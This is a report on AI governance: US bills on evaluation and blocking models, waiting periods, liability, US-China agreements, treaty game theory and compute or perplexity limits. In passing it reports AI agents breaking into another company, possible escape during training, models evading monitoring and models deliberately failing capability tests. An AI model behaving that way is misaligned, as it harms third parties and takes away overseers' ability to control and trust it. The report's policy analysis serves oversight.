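Three bills in Congress would let the US government do more than receive reports. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

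| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

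All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none is law. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, whereas a model under SAFE would have to meet standards set by the government.

The timing of the examination matters a great deal. Requiring a licence to sell a model would not have prevented OpenAI's accidents in July and September, because both began inside the company with models it was still testing or training. SAFE would require tests before a company deploys a model internally, which is better but could still be too late if an agent escapes during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks both when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally.

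Evaluators can also miss a dangerous ability, or find it only after weeks of work. A developer that can choose and pay its evaluator may prefer a lenient one. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill this autumn that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator that fails a model may still lose the next contract.

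### The power to stop a model

A power to block a model avoids the problem of setting the right fine, since a company can't treat a ban as a business expense. Deciding when the government may use that power is difficult. Anthropic's draft would allow a block only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

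Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent", because officials could know for months that a company had no reliable way to control its next model and still be unable to show that a disaster was about to happen. Passive loss of control would never meet the test, because people would hand over decisions gradually, without an emergency on any single day.

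If the trigger for an emergency power is vague, an official might hesitate until it is too late, or use the power against a company that has annoyed the president. SAFE's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and due process, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Bureau of AI adds that an emergency power needs a tested shutdown procedure.

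A separate bill from July would require companies to build a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop copies of a model running on the company's own computers, but not stolen copies or open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

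The broadest proposal would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban, officials would not have to judge each model's safety, but they would still have to decide which model was about to become superintelligent.

### Making AI wait before it improves AI

Amodei's essay of November 30 outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to build better ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the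 shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. A law could remove the pressure from American competitors by making them wait just as long.

The waiting period is most useful if AI research becomes very fast. Suppose each model could design and train a better successor in a week, but only after its own waiting period ended. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would lead to dangerous capabilities.

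| Wait after each model | Time for six generations and their waits |
|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks |
| 14 days | 18 weeks |
| 60 days | About 13 months |
| 90 days | About 19 months |

Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and he would rather the companies stopped altogether. The longer waits would at least give people time to examine each model before it changed the next one.

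They would also be easy to weaken. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, so a company could release many small updates and say that none of them advanced it. Older models could keep doing research during the wait. Someone would also have to decide whether using the new model to fix an ordinary program counts as improving future AI, and an inspector could check that only from the company's internal records.

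SAFE would act more directly by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how many resources it puts into new models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

### Making developers pay for harm

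Liability law can require a company that causes harm to compensate its victims. A court decides after the harm has happened, so no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. The company in the first section's example, which could earn $10 million by releasing a model early, would wait if it had to pay for all the damage it risked. But if everything it owned was worth $5 billion, it could lose no more than that. At a one-in-a-thousand risk, its expected loss would be only $5 million, so it would release the model early.

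Mandatory insurance would help with damage an insurer could pay for, but not with human extinction, which would leave no one to compensate. Liability is also poorly suited to lost wages, since employers don't normally owe compensation to workers replaced by cheaper machines.

The proposals differ on when developers should be liable. SAFE would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI safety law. Under Amodei's rule, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, whereas under SAFE it might only have to show that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. A House Democrat has also proposed making such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans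 To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million spends 20%. Slow approvals would also hurt a startup with one product more than a company with dozens.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does with most of SB 53. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, also based a company's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A startup that can afford to train a frontier model can probably also afford $20 million for compliance.

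The harder problem is that leading companies help write the rules. Karpf points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive was proposing regulation. Yet critics of Anthropic's draft bill mostly complained that it was too weak, rather than that it would shut out competitors. Lawmakers should therefore watch for lenient rules as well as rules that only the richest companies can follow.

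### Whether regulators have the skill and money

For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American testing body that became CAISI. Britain gave its AI Security Institute £66 million, or about $88 million, for 2025–26. Both amounts are small compared with what AI companies spend. Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to safety and reliability. If each costs the company $500,000 a year, together they cost $75 million, more than seven times the American body's 2024 budget.

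SAFE would need the largest public staff because it puts government evaluators inside companies. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on outside organisations, but these are scarce too. METR needed eleven weeks to study research speed at just one company, Anthropic. Demand for outside auditors is already rising. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

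Governments should respond to the shortage of evaluators by paying regulators more, not by going without them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of more than $900 million a year and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates. AI developers could pay similar fees to the government, which would then choose the evaluators. Hiring would still be difficult, since a company can offer a good evaluator far more than a civil service salary.

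### Whether strict law drives development abroad

A developer that dislikes American law could train its models in another country. Countries could still regulate the models it sells there, as the EU already does with American companies that offer models in Europe. The developer would also need data centres, electricity, staff and advanced chips, and the United States can restrict chip exports. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under SB 53, but this is weak evidence that developers will stay under stricter laws, because SB 53 requires so little of them. A long compulsory wait would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

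Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for American law than American companies moving abroad, because no American law can make a developer in China wait. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a delay shorter than the American lead, but a longer one would require China to accept limits too.

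### Money and votes in Congress

Companies and investors who oppose strict rules have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a light national standard instead of many state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman has since joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence, so political donations do not always predict which policies a donor will later support.

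Companies also lobby lawmakers directly. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Hashim and colleagues report that AI money in the 2028 campaign will probably far exceed what both sides spent on the 2026 elections.

Despite this spending, proposals in Congress have become stricter. In June, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas. But Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor.

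Congress is also slow. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Amodei warned in June that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help all three bills, although President Trump could veto any of them.

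SAFE's emergency powers would start almost as soon as it passed, but even after a quick vote, most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time.

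## Agreements between states

Neither the United States nor China can pass a law that makes the other's developers wait, so their governments would have to agree on a slowdown that covers both. A government can fine a company that breaks its rules, but nobody has that power over a large state, which can refuse to sign a treaty, withdraw from it or quietly break it. The other states can respond only by changing their own behavior. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping to it than by leaving.

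### Why few countries join

The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, used a simple model to show how hard this is to achieve. Suppose each of 100 identical countries can make an effort, such as cutting its pollution, that costs it 2.5 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. A country acting alone would lose 1.5 units overall, so it does nothing. If all 100 acted, each would gain 100 − 2.5 = 97.5 units.

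Now suppose some countries form a group and do whatever is best for its members.

- Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by acting, so they don't act.
- Three members each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they act. If one leaves, the other two stop and it gets nothing, so it stays.
- Four members each get 1.5. If one leaves, the other three carry on and it gets 3, so it leaves.

Larger groups shrink for the same reason as the group of four. The size of the stable group is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number. Here *c*/*b* is 2.5, so the group has three members. The other 97 countries make no effort and get 3 each, six times what each member gets. Together the 100 countries gain 292.5 out of a possible 9,750, or 3%.

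### What makes the group larger

Fear of a catastrophe can keep many more countries in an agreement. Suppose every country loses 10 in a disaster unless at least 60 act. If exactly 60 are acting, a country that quits saves 2.5 but loses 1 in ordinary benefits and 10 in the disaster, so all 60 stay. They still need a treaty to get started, because a country that expects the others to do nothing does best by doing nothing too. They also need to know roughly how many must act, because uncertainty about the threshold can remove the incentive to act, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

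Members can also penalise outsiders through trade. If each member's trade restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.05, a country gains by joining once more than 30 others belong, because the total penalty then exceeds the 1.5 it would lose by making the effort, net of its own benefit of 1. Past that point the rest of the world joins, but a smaller treaty loses members until only three are left. Members lose trade too, so their own losses must be small enough that they are still willing to impose the restrictions.

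Conditional entry solves the problem of getting more than 30 countries to join. A treaty can take effect only when 40 countries have ratified it, so that no country risks being bound by it when few others are. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions with an entry condition.

A condition without a penalty is weaker. Suppose a treaty lapses unless all 100 countries take part, and one leaves. The other 99 would each get 96.5 by carrying on without it, so the country that leaves can expect them to do so.

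### Few states matter, but one can be enough

AI is an easier case than climate in one respect, because fewer countries would need to take part. A climate treaty among three countries out of a hundred would be a poor one, but the United States and China have most of the computing power and talent for frontier AI, and a handful of other states control supplies that both need. If only three countries existed in Barrett's model, the stable group would include all of them.

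An agreement on advanced AI may achieve very little unless every AI power complies. The climate is almost as well protected when 97 out of 100 countries cut their emissions as when all of them do, but one AI power out of three can still build a system that nobody can control while the other two hold back. It may also overtake them while they wait, whereas a country that stays out of a climate treaty only saves money.

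A threat to end an agreement is more believable for AI than for the climate, because a state whose rival has started racing often does better to race too. Each side can therefore expect that if it cheats, the other will stop holding back. An AI treaty that takes effect only when both the United States and China ratify it would suit these incentives well.

### The unilateralist's curse

A holdout may have good intentions. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several actors want what is best for everyone, any one of them can take a step that affects them all, and each judges for itself whether the step is safe. The most optimistic one acts, so the group's decision depends on whoever is most likely to have underestimated the danger.

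Suppose going ahead with a superintelligence project would be a mistake, and each of ten governments has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. The table compares this risk with the risk under a rule that lets a project proceed only if more than half of the governments approve.

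| Governments able to go ahead | Chance of a mistake if each decides alone | Chance of a mistake if a majority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0003% |

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that actors in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by taking a vote. This would help less than the right-hand column shows, because governments read the same research and hear from the same companies, so they would often make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistake would be 5% with or without a vote. A vote could also block a safe project.

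An agreement can also reduce the danger by limiting how many states are able to develop advanced AI. This is one reason to control who gets advanced chips and to protect models from theft.

### Four designs

The proposals for an international agreement differ in how much they require of states and in how other states would respond to one that refuses. Deterrence, the last proposal in the table, doesn't need an agreement, although agreed rules could make it safer.

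| Design | What states give up | Who has to take part | What happens to a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | Superintelligence, until it is safe | Every state able to build it | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| US-China pacing deal | Some speed | The United States and China | Both could cut off its chips |
| Joint project | Their own frontier projects | The main AI powers | Members would have to stop rival projects |
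| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing by treaty | Any state able to sabotage a rival | Rivals disable its project |

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but it didn't explain how states would enforce one. The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, published a draft international agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 20 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

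Better algorithms would weaken this limit over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run at the limit could match one 27 times as large today. MIRI proposes lowering the limits when necessary and outlawing research that would make superintelligence easier to build. This would address the technical problem, but it raises a political objection because governments would have to police what scientists study. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. Countries would also give up whatever medicines and economic growth more capable AI would have brought, so the ban appeals mainly to people who think a catastrophe is likely.

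**A pacing deal.** *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) starts with the two states that matter most, the United States and China, and has them slow down together. But as with companies, a speed limit would keep China in second place, while a ceiling would end the United States' lead. Either side might also use the deal to gain ground in secret.

To address the first difficulty, the United States could relax its chip controls in return for China accepting limits and inspections. The second matters less if each side can detect cheating quickly and respond, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. They also want the United States to improve safety on its own, which it can do whether or not China signs an agreement.

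Several governments could build the most advanced AI together in one laboratory, as European states did with particle physics at CERN, and forbid such work elsewhere. Members would have no reason to race each other because they would all own the result. They could also vote on important decisions, which would reduce the unilateralist's curse.

Critics object that this would put enormous power in one place. A single failure of security or judgment there could affect the whole world, and a faction that seized the laboratory might not need anyone else's help. Supporters reply that a race also ends with one project in control, and its owners would answer to one country at most. However, the leading country would have to share its secrets before it could be sure the others would keep the agreement. American politics has leaned towards racing. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, a congressional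 commission on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

**Deterrence.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A state could spy on its rival's project, corrupt the training runs, launch cyberattacks on the power supply or, if all that failed, bomb the data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

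The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose a state gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone and succeeds, and 1 if its rival sabotages the attempt. Racing is then worse than holding back if the chance of sabotage exceeds one in three.

The main objection is that states may not know when to strike. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. Two states could therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both might expect to win a war. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack early, even if the fear was unfounded. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence,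 but a government might not want to rely on that.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states could agree in advance on which actions call for which response, build data centres away from cities and let each other inspect them. These measures would make deterrence safer, but two states that trusted each other enough to adopt them would already be close to a pacing deal. Deterrence may be more useful as a reason for states to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement.

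### What the United States and China have agreed

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and Trump went to Shenzhen in November for the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but the two leaders agreed on much less than they discussed.

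| Meeting | What they agreed | What they only said |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Xi wanted people to keep control of AI; Trump was reluctant to add guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November | By the US Treasury Secretary's account, that people must be involved in major military actions | Trump vowed to block "globalist regulation" of AI |

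The two governments published their own versions of the September agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", which China's State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The dialogue would next meet "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to the State Council. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that surpass people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

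In the same week, the Chinese and US armed forces agreed to sign "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing and managing crises, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

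The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the American government, and a prompt call could have explained what had happened. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Reporting an accident also reveals what a country's models can do, so both governments have a reason to report late or leave things out.

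Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could matter more than the channel, because the race models in an earlier section break down when the players disagree about the danger, and two governments that run the same tests are more likely to agree about it. But Bessent was describing a hope, and sharing a method doesn't oblige either side to share results or act on them.

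Bessent described the understanding about military AI in an interview after the trip, saying the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Requiring human involvement would not ensure human control, since an officer could approve every target within two seconds of seeing it.

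Some agreements are easy to keep because states give up little by following them. Few leaders want a machine to start a war without them, so they would mostly follow a rule against this even without a treaty. States would be tempted to break it in a crisis, when they fear that their leaders will respond too slowly or be killed before they can respond. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a nuclear launch, and warn that weaker states that are falling further behind might want something similar.

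None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi told Trump that their countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026). China has more to gain from that advice because it is behind.

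### Chip controls as a penalty

The United States limits the chips that China can buy. The most advanced chip available under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip. On November 16, two days before the APEC summit began, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to also restrict data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power.

These controls resemble the trade penalties in Barrett's model, except that his penalty ends when a country joins the treaty, whereas China faces the chip controls however carefully it develops AI. The controls therefore don't give China a reason to be careful, though they may slow it down, which would give the United States more time to be careful if it chooses to use that time.

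The United States could offer to relax its controls on chip exports to China in return for limits on AI development that it can check. It couldn't take back chips after they were sold, so China might accept them and then break the agreement. Rented computing power is safer to offer because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes.

The offer will lose value if China learns to make equally good chips. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators expect American restrictions to speed this up. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the delay, the United States can bargain with chips for some years, but not indefinitely.

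### The United Nations and the G20

Most countries can't build frontier AI, but they would be harmed by any disaster it caused. In 2025, the United Nations (UN) set up two bodies that give these countries a voice but have no power to compel states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it.

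On September 21, 2026, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, but Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 23, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident reporting. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

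Trump repeated his position in Shenzhen, telling APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*. He rejects global rules but can still make agreements with China alone, as he did in September. A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, but other countries would have little say in how much risk the two accepted on their behalf.

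Those countries have some leverage because AI companies want their customers. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, urges every country to license AI companies, hold them liable and shut out any that can't meet basic safety requirements. Shutting a company out of a market is a trade penalty of the kind in Barrett's model. A small country that did this alone would mostly deprive its own people of AI, but thirty acting together could cost a developer a large part of its revenue. China, too, has been forming AI partnerships, signing up 28 countries, most of them poorer, at a conference in Shanghai in July, Asia Times reports. If the world splits into an American and a Chinese bloc, a company shut out of one could still sell in the other.

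Britain plans to seek a compact on AI in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 is small enough to negotiate in and includes the United States, China and the European Union. It cannot enforce a compact, and it works by consensus, so Trump could block this one too. An entry condition might make the proposal easier for him and Xi to accept, because neither the United States nor China would have to slow down until the other had agreed to.

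## Measuring AI progress and checking that limits are kept

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would need to know what the limit was and whether the other was keeping to it. Rival companies would need to know the same. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI system is, so any limit has to apply to something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to build the system.

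### Limits on computing power

Computing power is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risks. Proposed international bans start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

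A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it by counting chips and days. But it is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to limit dangerous development directly.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, twice the rate in the previous section's example. At that rate, a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the operations needed a year earlier.

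| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |

After three years, the run would fall below the threshold of even the strictest proposed ban. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover many more developers. David Sacks made a similar complaint in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold can be both too broad and too lax, because cheaper chips let small companies cross it while better algorithms let dangerous models stay under it.

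The second problem may already have arrived. On December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would put them below California's threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong called this bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, assumes that every data centre big enough to exploit new algorithms would be monitored. Another commenter replied that the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

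Training thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses while it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming progress would come from ever larger training runs just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they respond.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of AI progress that reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text it hasn't seen before. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

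Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text. A lower loss is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Over this seemingly small improvement, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open mathematical problems, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

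Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it well enough. He didn't say where the first limit should be. He also acknowledged that publishing these measurements shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

The figures are hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. An inspector could partly solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character instead of per token.

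Kaplan raised a more basic objection, that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. He compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

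| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

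These are strong arguments against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Even a limit on perplexity alone might slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If so, a cap would cut the speed of progress by about half at most, which is as much as pacing required of the two firms in the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model. But progress might slow by less than that, because companies under a cap would move money into reinforcement learning. Ivanov also isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models.

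### Limits on what models can do

Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability tests can show progress that loss misses. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

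Tests become less useful as AI models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. A model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once several models score close to 93%, the test can't show which is more capable.

This is a serious problem for a limit, because inspectors would have to show that a model *can't* do something. A model's failure on a test shows only that the testers didn't get it to succeed, and a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that companies are losing the tests they use to argue that their models' risks stay below a given level.

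Tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent accidents during training, like OpenAI's in September. It therefore makes sense to limit several things at once. Before training, a developer knows how much computing power it will use. During pretraining it can follow the loss, and it gets most of its test results afterwards.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that to check an agreement, inspectors have to find out where the chips are, how developers use them and what the resulting models can do. The table lists the main methods. Nobody has yet used them to enforce an AI treaty, so the timings are rough judgements.

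| Method | What it can reveal | How soon | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who owns the chips | Before a data centre opens | Records exist, but no international register |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | During construction or soon after opening | Available now |
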